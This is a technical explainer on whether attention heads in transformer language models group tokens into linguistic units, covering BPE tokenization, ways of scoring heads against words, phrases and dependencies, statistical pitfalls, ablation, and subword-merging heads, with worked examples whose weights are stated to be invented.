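# Do attention heads in language models group tokens into words, phrases and numbers?

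## What does it mean for an attention head to group tokens?

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a document or a piece hidden from them. Most are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, strings of digits or punctuation marks, and it keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token's vector to another's. The base version of BERT, a fairly small model from 2018, has 144 of them.

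Vaswani and colleagues observed in 2017 that individual heads in their model had learned different tasks, and that many seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence. The narrower question here is whether the tokens a head links are ones a linguist would also group together, such as the pieces of one word, the words of one phrase or the digits of one number.

### How text becomes tokens

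Most models split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Their procedure first splits every word in a training text into single characters and adds an end-of-word mark. It then counts all adjacent pairs of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. Merges never cross word boundaries, and the only setting is the number of merges. On a toy dictionary of *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, the first four merges produce *r* with an end mark, then *lo*, then *low*, then *er* with an end mark. New text goes through the same merges in the same order, so *lower*, which is not in the dictionary, becomes *low* + *er*.

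A grammarian would approve of that cut, but it is partly luck. The procedure counts pairs and has no notion of a suffix. Bostrom and Durrett (2020), in *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining*, compared BPE's cuts in English words with the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a word. Only 38.6% of the cuts fell on a morpheme boundary, and the cuts found only 12.9% of the boundaries there were. *Tricycles* came out as *t* + *ric* + *y* + *cles*. Frequency itself does much of the damage: an ending like *-s* follows so many different letters that the merges glue it to whatever stands before it. (The second figure also has a harmless cause, since many common words with several morphemes stay whole.)

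Unigram tokenization, an alternative, did better in the same comparison, at 62.2% and 20.1%. BPE is still the de facto standard. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training via Byte-level Simulation* (2026) attributes this partly to the influence of early open models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA.

Newer tokenizers have not fixed this. In *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025) gave the tokenizers of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 a precision of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match with stems and affixes. Their method leaves out languages such as Arabic and Chinese, whose words seldom divide neatly into a stem and an affix. How well the tokens matched accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in scores on language tasks, and the correlation was slightly negative. So models cope well with badly placed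 cuts, which suggests that they rebuild words internally. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, call this rebuilding detokenization, and attention heads are the obvious place to look for part of it.

The same word can also be tokenized differently depending on whether a space comes before it, because tokenizers usually attach the preceding space to the word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of *Ralph*, which is a single token after a space but splits into *R* and *alph* at the start of a paragraph.

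### An example sentence

Take the sentence *By and large, the press mocked the preposterous plan of 1848.* The BPE tokenizer that Bostrom and Durrett trained cuts *preposterous* into *prep* + *ost* + *erous* and *1848* into *184* + *8*. Suppose that every other word is one token. The model then reads sixteen tokens:

By / and / large / , / the / press / mocked / the / prep / ost / erous / plan / of / 184 / 8 / .

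A linguist would mark these units in it, with no reference to any model:

| Linguistic unit | Kind | Tokens, by position |
|---|---|---|
| by and large | fixed expression | 1–3 |
| the press | noun phrase | 5–6 |
| preposterous | word | 9–11 |
| the preposterous plan | noun phrase | 8–12 |
| the preposterous plan of 1848 | longer noun phrase | 8–15 |
| 1848 | number | 14–15 |

As the table shows, units nest. The word is inside a noun phrase, which is inside a longer one. *By and large* differs from the phrases because nobody could work out its meaning from its preposition, conjunction and adjective. Two words can also be joined by a labelled link, called a dependency. For instance, *plan* is the object of *mocked*, although four tokens separate them.

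### What a head computes

For each token, a head multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices. The results are a query, a key and a value. Stack the queries of all tokens as the rows of a matrix $Q$, and the keys and values likewise as $K$ and $V$, and the head's calculation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ holds a score for every pair of tokens. Each score is the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, and it is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key, 64 in the original model. Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ because a sum of 64 independent random terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has a variance of 64. Without the division, scores would typically be about 8 away from zero, the softmax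 would put almost all the weight on one token, and the signal the model learns from would nearly vanish.

The softmax turns each row of scores into shares. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These shares are the attention weights. Writing $\alpha_{ij}$ for the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the head's output for token $i$ is a weighted mix of values:

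$$o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The weights for each token sum to 1, so even if nothing in the sentence is relevant to *mocked*, the head must still distribute the full weight for *mocked* across one or more tokens.

The attention formula does not take word order into account. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains that the original transformer therefore adds a position signal to each token's starting vector, while most current models build it into the queries and keys. Without such a signal, a head would have no way to give neighbouring tokens more weight.

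A layer runs several heads in parallel, and a model stacks many layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the layers as connected by a residual stream, which holds, for each token, the running sum of its starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. The usual formula for a layer joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues also showed that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding up the outputs, so we can describe what a single head does. The other part of a layer, the MLP, transforms each token's vector without input from other tokens. In a standard transformer, then, information from *prep* can reach *erous* only through attention.

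Models differ in which tokens a head can draw on. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built BERT, whose heads can draw on tokens to the left and to the right, and trained it to guess hidden tokens. In GPT and Llama models, a head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. A mask enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives that token a weight of exactly 0. Zhang and colleagues call this left-only design the predominant one today.

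This difference matters a lot for grouping. In BERT, *prep* and *erous* can attend to each other. In a GPT-style model, *prep* can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model cannot combine all the pieces of the word until it reaches the last one. Similarly, at *184* the model cannot yet distinguish 1848 from 1849.

### Three senses of grouping

Papers that report groups of tokens do not all measure the same thing.

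Some researchers use attention weights to identify groups, treating two tokens as belonging together if one attends strongly to the other. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) applied this method to BERT. For each word, they found the other word to which a head gave the most weight, then compared these links with grammatical relations. The links have a direction, since *plan* may attend to *mocked* while *mocked* attends to something else.

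The tokenizer had split about 8% of the words in their data. To get word-level attention, they summed the attention going to the pieces of a split word and averaged the attention coming from them. This is sensible for a study of grammar, but it treats *prep*, *ost* and *erous* as one word from the start, so it cannot show whether any head joins them.

Other researchers compare a head's output vectors. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) argue that attention weights are only an intermediate step, since the output vectors are what the rest of the network receives. They ran 128-token texts through BERT and multiplied the matrix of a head's 128 output vectors by its own transpose. Each cell of the resulting 128 × 128 table holds the dot product of two tokens' outputs, and a high value means that the head has given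 the two tokens similar content.

The two readings can disagree about the same head. Suppose that in one BERT head, *press* and *plan* both put all their attention weight on *mocked*. A researcher using the weights would report that the head links verbs with their subjects and objects, while one using the outputs would report that it groups nouns together. The head gives both nouns the same output vector, even though neither attends to the other.

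Output similarity also has a weakness, because Halevi and colleagues did not scale the vectors to equal length. A token with a very long output vector can therefore score high with many others, whatever their content. They report that a head's strongest pairs mostly share a single token, which they interpret as specialization, but vector length might explain some of this pattern.

In the remaining sense, groups are explicitly built into the model. *Composing Sparse Attention via Learned Grouping* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of learned reference vectors to each layer and assigns every token to the groups whose reference vectors it matches best. Two distant tokens can attend to each other only if they share a group. Researchers can read the assignments directly instead of inferring groups from a pattern of weights. But the assignments apply to a whole layer, so they do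 not show what any single head does.

### Units and categories

In one trained version of that system with eight groups, Yao and colleagues found a group that was 96% punctuation, another of determiners such as *the* and *a*, and another of prepositions such as *to*, *of* and *in*. The model learned these linguistic categories without labels. A category contains tokens of one kind, which can be scattered through the text, while a unit is a run of adjacent tokens that together form one word, phrase, expression or number. In the example sentence, *By* and *of* share a category, as do the two occurrences of *the*. *Prep*, *ost* and *erous* form a unit. Shuffling the sixteen tokens would destroy the units but not change the categories.

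The system's design makes categories the more likely result. Tokens within a local window attend to one another regardless of their groups, so training creates little pressure to put neighbours in the same group. The groups determine only which distant tokens can exchange information.

A more recent method that sorts tokens without any training gives a similar result. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) divides the keys of an existing model into 256 clusters. One cluster contained environmental vocabulary from several separate passages, along with less closely related words from medicine, history and mathematics. The method compares keys before the model encodes position in them, so adjacency can again have little effect on the clusters.

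Output similarity produces different kinds of pairs. In a text about airport policing, one of the BERT heads that Halevi and colleagues examined paired *airport* near the start with *airport* more than a hundred tokens later. Two occurrences of the same word form the narrowest kind of category. Another head paired *central* with *government*, which are adjacent in the phrase *central government departments*, but it also paired *war* with *1974*, which are 24 tokens apart and don't form a phrase.

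Dependencies fit neither description exactly. *Mocked* and *plan* are neither adjacent nor of the same kind, but *plan* is the object of *mocked*, and both belong to the phrase *mocked the preposterous plan of 1848*. A head that follows such links tracks the structure of the sentence, so, unlike a head that collects prepositions, it bears on whether heads group tokens into units.

### Why a match would matter

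Interpretability research tries to explain a network by what its parts do. Elhage and colleagues compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Naming parts by their jobs makes the explanation much easier. If a head reliably joined the pieces of split words, a researcher could record that as its job and test the prediction that removing the head would harm the model's handling of split words such as *preposterous* but not whole words such as *plan*. Zhang and colleagues list roles that researchers have already assigned to heads. Previous-token heads, for example, attend mainly to the token just before the current one.

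However, a name based on a head's attention weights describes only half of what the head does. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separate from what it carries over, and that different matrices control each. A head could always attend from *erous* to *prep* and still pass on nothing that helps to identify the word.

A head can also get the wrong name simply because someone looked at too few of its links. A previous-token head links *erous* to *ost*, *8* to *184* and *large* to *and*. Anyone who saw only those three links would conclude that the head joins words, numbers and fixed expressions. But it also links the second *the* to *mocked* and the comma after *By and large* to *large*, only because those tokens are adjacent.

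## How is the match with linguistic units measured?

If we look at only three attention links, a head that attends to the previous token can seem to be joining words. To avoid this mistake, researchers score the head over every token in a large text and compare its score with that of a simple rule. The choice of measure also matters, because the same attention weights can match grammar well under one measure and poorly under another.

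### The most-attended word as a prediction

The most-attended-word links that Clark and colleagues drew from BERT amount to the predictions of a classifier that needs no training. For word $i$, the prediction is

$$\hat{\jmath}(i)=\arg\max_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}$$

A head's accuracy on a relation is the share of cases in which the predicted word is the one at the other end of the link. Suppose that a head in a BERT-style model gives the weights below to part of the example sentence. (All weights in these worked examples are invented.)

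| From ↓ to → | , | the | press | mocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| press | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| mocked | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

These three words have two grammatical links: *the* belongs to *press*, and *press* is the subject of *mocked*. The head predicts *press* for *the* and *mocked* for *press*, so it scores two out of two.

This measure does not account for the size of the largest weight. A weight of 0.26 that is only slightly larger than the others counts as much as one of 0.99, and most heads spread their attention widely. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) divides each head's weight among twelve destinations, such as the previous token, the tokens two to eight back, or an earlier copy of the current token. In the median head, the destination with the most weight received less than a quarter of the total.

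### The share of attention inside a unit

A measure that does use the size of the weights is the share that stays inside a unit $U$:

$$S(U)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\;\sum_{j\in U,\,j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}$$

In a GPT-style model, the average should leave out the unit's first token, which has no earlier piece of the unit to attend to. Suppose *ost* puts 0.3 of its attention on *prep*, 0.1 on *the* and 0.6 on *By*, while *erous* puts 0.2 on *prep*, 0.1 on *ost*, 0.1 on *mocked* and 0.6 on *By*. Both tokens put 0.3 of their attention inside *preposterous*, so the average is 0.30.

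But *By* may be an attention sink, a token (often the first in the text) that receives much attention though it carries little relevant information. If we drop it and rescale the rest, the share rises to 0.75. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context* excludes sinks from every share and counts them separately. Either choice is defensible, but a 0.30 that includes sinks is not comparable with a 0.75 that excludes them.

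A share also needs a baseline to show whether it is high or low. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) used the mean over all heads as the baseline. In one head, nouns received 43% of the attention, compared with a mean of 21%.

### From token attention to word attention

Linguists annotate words, while heads work on tokens. Clark and colleagues' conversion, which sums over the pieces attended to and averages over the pieces attending, gives the following weight from word $W$ to word $V$:

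$$A_{WV}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}\sum_{j\in V}\alpha_{ij}$$

Averaging keeps each word's weights summing to 1, but it can change the answer:

| From ↓ to → | the | preposterous (all pieces) | plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| prep | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ost | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| erous | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| **average** | **0.42** | **0.25** | **0.33** |

The word-level prediction for *preposterous* is *the*, although the word's last piece puts 0.80 of its attention on *plan*, the noun that the adjective describes. The middle column is ignored because the prediction must be a different word. If 95% of a head's attention went to joining the pieces of words, its grammar score would come from the other 5%.

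Other researchers convert differently. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, summed in both directions, so the weights from a three-piece word add up to 3. That leaves its most-attended word unchanged but triples its influence in any comparison with other words. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, let the last piece stand for the whole word as the one attending. This suits GPT-style models, where only the last piece can draw on all the others. (Such a model could not produce the table above, since *plan* comes after *erous*.)

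### Boundaries

Another approach uses a head's weights to cut the text and compares the cuts with a linguist's. One rule is to cut between two neighbouring tokens whenever the second gives the first a weight below 0.5. Here it is on *the preposterous plan of 1848*, with word boundaries as the standard:

| Gap | Weight on previous token | Head's cut? | Word boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the / prep | 0.1 | yes | yes |
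| prep / ost | 0.8 | no | no |
| ost / erous | 0.7 | no | no |
| erous / plan | 0.6 | no | yes |
| plan / of | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| of / 184 | 0.6 | no | yes |
| 184 / 8 | 0.4 | yes | no |

Precision is the share of the head's cuts that are correct, here 2/3. Recall is the share of true boundaries that the head found, here 2/4. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times 0.67\times 0.50}{0.67+0.50}=0.57$$

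The head does worse than a rule that cuts at every gap, treating each token as a word. That rule uses no information, yet it has a precision of 4/7 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.73.

For phrases, researchers apply the same formula to whole spans, and a span counts as correct only if both of its ends match.

### Trees

Since units nest, some researchers build a complete tree from a head's weights. Htut and colleagues used the maximum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the largest total weight:

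$$T^{*}=\arg\max_{T}\sum_{(i,j)\in T}\alpha_{ij}$$

In their version, the tree starts from the sentence's main word, taken from the human annotation, and its links run from a word to the words it attends to. For *the press mocked*, the first table allows three trees starting from *mocked*:

- *mocked* → *press* → *the*: 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8
- *mocked* → *press* and *mocked* → *the*: 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9
- *mocked* → *the* → *press*: 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0

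The method picks the last tree, which correctly links *the* with *press* but wrongly attaches *mocked* to *the*. If we ignore the direction of links, as Htut and colleagues did, the score is one link out of two. The method relies on the assumption that grammatically linked words have higher attention weights between them than other pairs of words do. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) rejects that assumption, because a high weight may also mean that the words are similar or refer to the same thing.

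Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, built phrase trees instead. They noticed that words in the same phrase often distribute their attention in similar ways. For each pair of neighbouring words, they therefore calculated a syntactic distance

$$d_i=f\big(g(w_i),\,g(w_{i+1})\big)$$

where $g$ returns a word's row of attention weights and $f$ measures how far apart two rows are. They cut the sentence at the largest distance, then cut each part in the same way. One of their choices for $f$ was the Hellinger distance:

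$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_j\left(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{q_j}\right)^2}$$

With the weights in the first table, the distance is 0.84 between *the* and *press* and 0.76 between *press* and *mocked*. The cut falls after *the*, which breaks up the noun phrase *the press*.

So a head with a perfect score for links scores only 50% for its dependency tree, and the phrase method picks out the wrong phrase. That method fails here because it gives higher scores to words that attend to the same places, whereas in this head *the* and *press* attend to different words. A low score may mean only that the measure was designed to detect another kind of grouping.

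### Explicit groups

If a model assigns tokens to groups directly, researchers don't have to infer links between tokens. The usual score is purity, the fraction of the $N$ tokens that belong to the most common category in their group.

$$\text{purity}=\frac1N\sum_k\max_c|G_k\cap C_c|$$

Two of the sixteen tokens in the example sentence are punctuation marks. If one group holds both of them plus two words, and another holds the remaining twelve tokens, purity is (2 + 12)/16 = 0.875. But putting all sixteen tokens in one group also gives 14/16 = 0.875, even though this doesn't separate punctuation from words at all.

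Mutual information does separate these cases. It measures, in bits, how much a token's group reveals about its category:

$$I(G;C)=\sum_{g,c}p(g,c)\log_2\frac{p(g,c)}{p(g)\,p(c)}$$

The two-group arrangement scores 0.29 bits out of a possible 0.54, and the single big group scores 0. At the other extreme, giving each token its own group gets the maximum score on both measures. A fair test therefore requires shuffling the tokens among groups of the same sizes and scoring the result for comparison.

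Yao and colleagues call their punctuation group 96% pure but don't give a chance level for comparison. If punctuation were as common in their text as in the example sentence, a random group would be about 12.5% punctuation, so 96% would be far above chance. Purity still wouldn't measure how many of the text's punctuation marks landed in other groups.

### What a simple rule would score

Position alone explains a lot of apparent grammar. Compare a previous-token head with a head that really joins the pieces of words:

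| | Previous-token head | Word-joining head |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on previous token at *ost*, *erous* and *8* | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weight on previous token at the 12 tokens that follow a boundary | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Links above 0.5 that stay inside a word or number | 3 of 15 | 3 of 3 |

A head that joins the pieces of a word and a head that always attends to the previous token both look perfect if they are tested only on tokens that continue a word. They differ only at tokens that begin a new word, where the previous-token head still attends to the token before the word boundary. Any test of word-joining therefore has to include tokens that begin words.

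For phrases, the fair comparison is with random spans of the same length, because a head that attends only by position can still keep most of its weight inside a phrase. Suppose a GPT-style head always splits its weight equally between the two preceding tokens. For the five tokens of *the preposterous plan*, the weights that stay inside the phrase are 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.70. Attention spread evenly over all sixteen tokens would put only 5/16, or 0.31, inside the phrase. But almost any other run of five tokens, such as *, the press mocked the*, also scores 0.70 with this head.

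The two words in a dependency are often a typical distance apart, so Clark and colleagues compared heads with the best fixed offset, such as "always the next word". For nouns that modify other nouns, their best BERT head reached 70.4% in 2019 and the fixed offset 70.2%. Htut and colleagues also compared BERT with a version that had random weights, which was much easier to beat than an offset. For adjectives and their nouns, BERT's best head scored 84.0%, about 73 points above the random model (11.1%) but only about 5 above the most common offset (78.7%).

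For phrase trees, a simple rule is right-branching, in which each cut splits off the first remaining word and leaves the rest together, as in (the (press (mocked ...))). This shape is often right for English because English phrases tend to open with their governing word, as in *mocked the plan*. *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports an F1 of 35.8 for the rule on English, against 18.3 for random trees. Reversing the word order of every sentence lowered the rule's F1 to 10.4.

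They used this reversal as a test, because an unbiased method should do equally well in both directions. When every word could attend to every other, random attention weights scored almost the same in both directions (18.3 and 18.4). When words could attend only to the left, as in GPT-style models, they scored 20.4 on English and 13.2 on the reversed text.

Such a bias can arise even in a head that has learned nothing. If each word spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, the first three words have the attention rows (1), (½, ½) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The Hellinger distances between neighbouring rows are 0.54, 0.43, 0.37 and so on, always shrinking. Cutting at the largest distance therefore splits off the first word every time, which gives exactly the right-branching tree, the strongest simple rule for English.

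### Choosing the best of 144 heads

Most reported scores are for the best head, which scores highest partly because of luck. Suppose that all 144 heads in BERT-base have a true accuracy of 40% on some relation and that their errors are independent. The best head will then score nearly 70% on average with 20 examples, about 53% with 100, and about 41% with 10,000. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the head on one set of sentences and scoring it on another.

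Luck is therefore most likely to inflate the scores for rare relations. Htut and colleagues chose the best of BERT-large's 384 heads for each relation using the same data on which they reported the result. BERT's score on clausal subjects (as in *what he said surprised us*) rose from 48.1% to 63.0% after extra training on a reasoning task. All their scores for this relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that there were only 27 examples. The improvement would then be from 13 correct answers to 17. The random model also got its highest score, 22.2%, on this relation, as one would expect if luck were helping.

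Clark and colleagues describe no held-out data for choosing heads either, but on common relations in a large corpus this should matter little.

Choosing heads with annotated sentences also gives the method human help. Kim and colleagues chose theirs on a validation set, and *Unsupervised and Few-shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports that this choice strongly affects the scores. In *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) examined parsers that other researchers called unsupervised but had tuned on 1,700 annotated sentences. An ordinary supervised parser trained on 50 sentences and tuned on 5 beat them all. *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* (2020) ranks heads without annotated trees, partly because a model may have learned sensible phrases that differ from the annotators' conventions.

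Statistical tests help only if they correct for the number of heads tested. At the usual 5% level, about seven of 144 heads with no real match will pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study that found signs of social emotion in a dead fish because the researchers deliberately left out this kind of correction. The paper also recommends running the whole analysis on a randomized network, since some effects are large compared with chance but not compared with the effects in such a network. To account for variation between texts, *The heads hypothesis* (2021) assigns a role to a head only if a test shows that the head's mean score across inputs exceeds a set threshold.

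### Do the weights measure influence?

An attention weight determines how much of a token's vector the head takes, but that vector may be long or short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector entering the layer, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value, and $W^O$ maps the value back into the residual stream. The rewriting works because matrix multiplication distributes over addition. Each token therefore contributes a separate vector to the result, and Kobayashi and colleagues measured that vector's length, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$, instead of the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ alone.

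Suppose *erous* gives 0.60 of its attention to the comma, 0.25 to *prep* and 0.15 to *ost*, and that the transformed vectors have lengths 0.5, 4 and 3. Multiplying each attention weight by the matching length gives 0.30, 1.00 and 0.45. The comma gets most of the attention but has the smallest effect, so the head is joining the pieces of the word.

In BERT, commas, full stops and the special markers at the ends of passages received a great deal of attention, but their vectors were short. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the end-of-passage marker and −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so correcting for vector length matters most where sinks are involved.

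Length has a weakness of its own, because long vectors can cancel out. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, used a contribution score that compares each vector $z_j$ with the total $y$:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j,y)=\max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z_j-y\rVert_1,\;0\big)$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total gives each vector's share. For example, $z_1=(3,0)$, $z_2=(-2,0)$ and $z_3=(1,1)$ add up to $y=(2,1)$. Their proximities are 1, 0 and 2, so their shares are 1/3, 0 and 2/3. The largest share goes to $z_3$, which would rank last by length.

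In Ferrando and Voita's method, the total includes every head in the layer and the token's own residual stream, so a head with a very clear pattern can still get a low score if it adds little. The method treats the attention weights as fixed, so it does not explain why the head attended where it did.

### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made the best-known case against using attention weights to explain a model's predictions. Their networks read a text in both directions and then used a single attention layer to classify it. The ranking of words by attention correlated only weakly with their ranking by effect on the prediction, at about 0.4 for sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. Jain and Wallace could also substitute very different weights without changing the prediction. For example, one negative review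 got the same score whether the attention was on *waste* or on *was*.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model computes its attention weights with parts trained together with the rest of the model, so replacing the weights by hand, one text at a time, does not produce a model that would compute those weights itself. They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. On some of the datasets, learned weights barely improved the score. For news topics, the model scored 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal weights.

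In their most direct test, they gave fixed weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with alternative weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original model's weights had evidently picked out useful words. On one medical task, though, the alternative weights did just as well.

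*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned simple classifiers, not transformers. One of Jain and Wallace's results suggests why the objection may still apply to transformers. In their original network, the vector at *was* already contained information from neighbouring words before it reached the attention layer. When the network processed each word separately before that layer, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.7 on the same two datasets. Every transformer layer after the first also receives vectors that mix information from several tokens, so attention to *ost* in a late layer may bring in much more than *ost*. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

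Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in GPT-2, OPT and Llama 3.2. This raised the attention to these tokens by 16–24% but did not reliably improve the models' predictions. However, they ran the Llama tests with only two random seeds, and they confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions apart, while the predictions depended on longer distances. They also changed every head at once, so the result cannot rule out that a particular head depends on a particular link between tokens.

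The claim that heads group tokens is narrower than the one Jain and Wallace tested. A head can join *prep* to *erous* even if its weights don't explain why the model called a review negative. But the claim still requires that the model uses information carried by the link, and researchers have to intervene on the model to test that.

### Removing a head and swapping its output

Ablation means disabling a component and measuring how much the model's performance drops. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the main versions. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, which may give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Mean ablation reduces this risk by replacing the head's output with its average over a dataset. Researchers can also train a switch for each head, with a penalty for keeping heads on, and see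 which heads stay on.

Ablating a head confirms a supposed role only if the damage falls mainly on the tokens that the role concerns. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) instead starts without a supposed role. It ablates one head, finds the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsen most and then looks for a common pattern. The affected tokens also have to be compared with a baseline. In the example sentence, 3 of the 16 tokens are later pieces of a word or number, so about 19% of the affected tokens would be later pieces by chance.

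Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. A researcher could run the model on the example sentence, then again with *preposterous* replaced by another three-piece word. Copying one head's output at the last piece from the first run into the second would show whether that output pushes the predictions towards *preposterous*.

The result depends on the comparison text. Ferrando and Voita studied a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a range of years with a later year. When they compared ordinary prompts with prompts whose first year ended in 01, the heads thought to do the task showed little difference, because the model still had to choose an ending larger than 01. When the first year in the comparison prompts ended in 00 instead, any ending except 00 was larger, and the same heads showed a clear difference.

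Ablation can miss a head's function when another head does the same job. Removing either head changes little, and only removing both reveals what they do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts this redundancy among the main obstacles to causal explanations of networks. A head may therefore group tokens even if removing it alone has no effect.

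## Do some heads join the pieces of a split word?

Several teams have found heads that join the pieces of a split word, in both translation models and GPT-style models, mostly in the first few layers. Papers call them BPE-merging heads, subword-merging heads or subjoiner heads, but all three terms mean a head that carries information between the pieces of one word. The evidence varies a lot in quality. Most of it comes from observing which tokens the heads attend to, not from removing the heads, and one of the best-known scores is high even for heads that join nothing.

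### A translation model with sparse attention

Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, described such a head in a model that translated English into German. They had changed the way the model computes attention weights. The softmax can never give a token a weight of exactly zero, because $e$ raised to any power is positive, so a head that needs only two tokens still takes a little from every other token in the sentence. Correia and colleagues replaced it with a function called α-entmax:

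$$p_j=\big[(\alpha-1)\,z_j-\tau\big]_+^{\,1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here $z_j$ is the score of token $j$, the brackets with a plus sign turn negative numbers into zero, and $\tau$ is whatever threshold makes the weights sum to 1. Tokens that fall below the threshold get no weight at all. As α approaches 1, the function becomes the softmax, and higher values give sparser weights:

| Score | Softmax (α = 1) | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
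|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Tokens with equal scores still get equal weights. At α = 2, scores of 2, 2 and 0 give weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so a head can divide its attention evenly between two pieces of a word and give the rest of the sentence no weight. In one version of the model, each head learned its own α between 1 and 2 during training, and translation quality did not drop.

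One head in the first layer of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence, ended training with α = 1.91. It mostly attended to the current token, but when that token was part of a split or hyphenated word, it often spread its weight over two or three neighbouring pieces. The head kept 99.09% of its weight inside the current word, more than any head in the other models.

Correia and colleagues also gave every head a merging score. For each split word, the score was the largest weight from any one piece to the word's other pieces. No head in the ordinary softmax model scored above 80%. The two best heads scored 83.3% and 85.6% in a model with α fixed at 1.5, and 88.5% and 89.8% in the model that learned α.

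A footnote changes how we should read these figures. A whole word has no other pieces, so its score is the weight that the token gives to itself. Suppose that the tokenizer splits 8% of words, as in Clark and colleagues' BERT data, that each split word has two pieces, and that a head's score is its average over all words. Four invented heads would then score as follows:

| Where the head puts its weight | Split words | Whole words | Average |
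|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the current token | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Evenly on both pieces of a split word, otherwise on the current token | 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Always on the previous token | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| On the other piece of a split word, otherwise on an attention sink | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |

The first head joins no pieces, yet it scores higher than every head that Correia and colleagues measured, and it would keep 100% of its weight inside the current word. The footnote is useful because it gives previous-token heads a very low score, but it makes the comparison between models hard to interpret. α-entmax makes it easier for a head to put its full weight on one token, so some of the sparse models' advantage may come from sharper attention to the current token. Scoring only split words would have avoided this problem.

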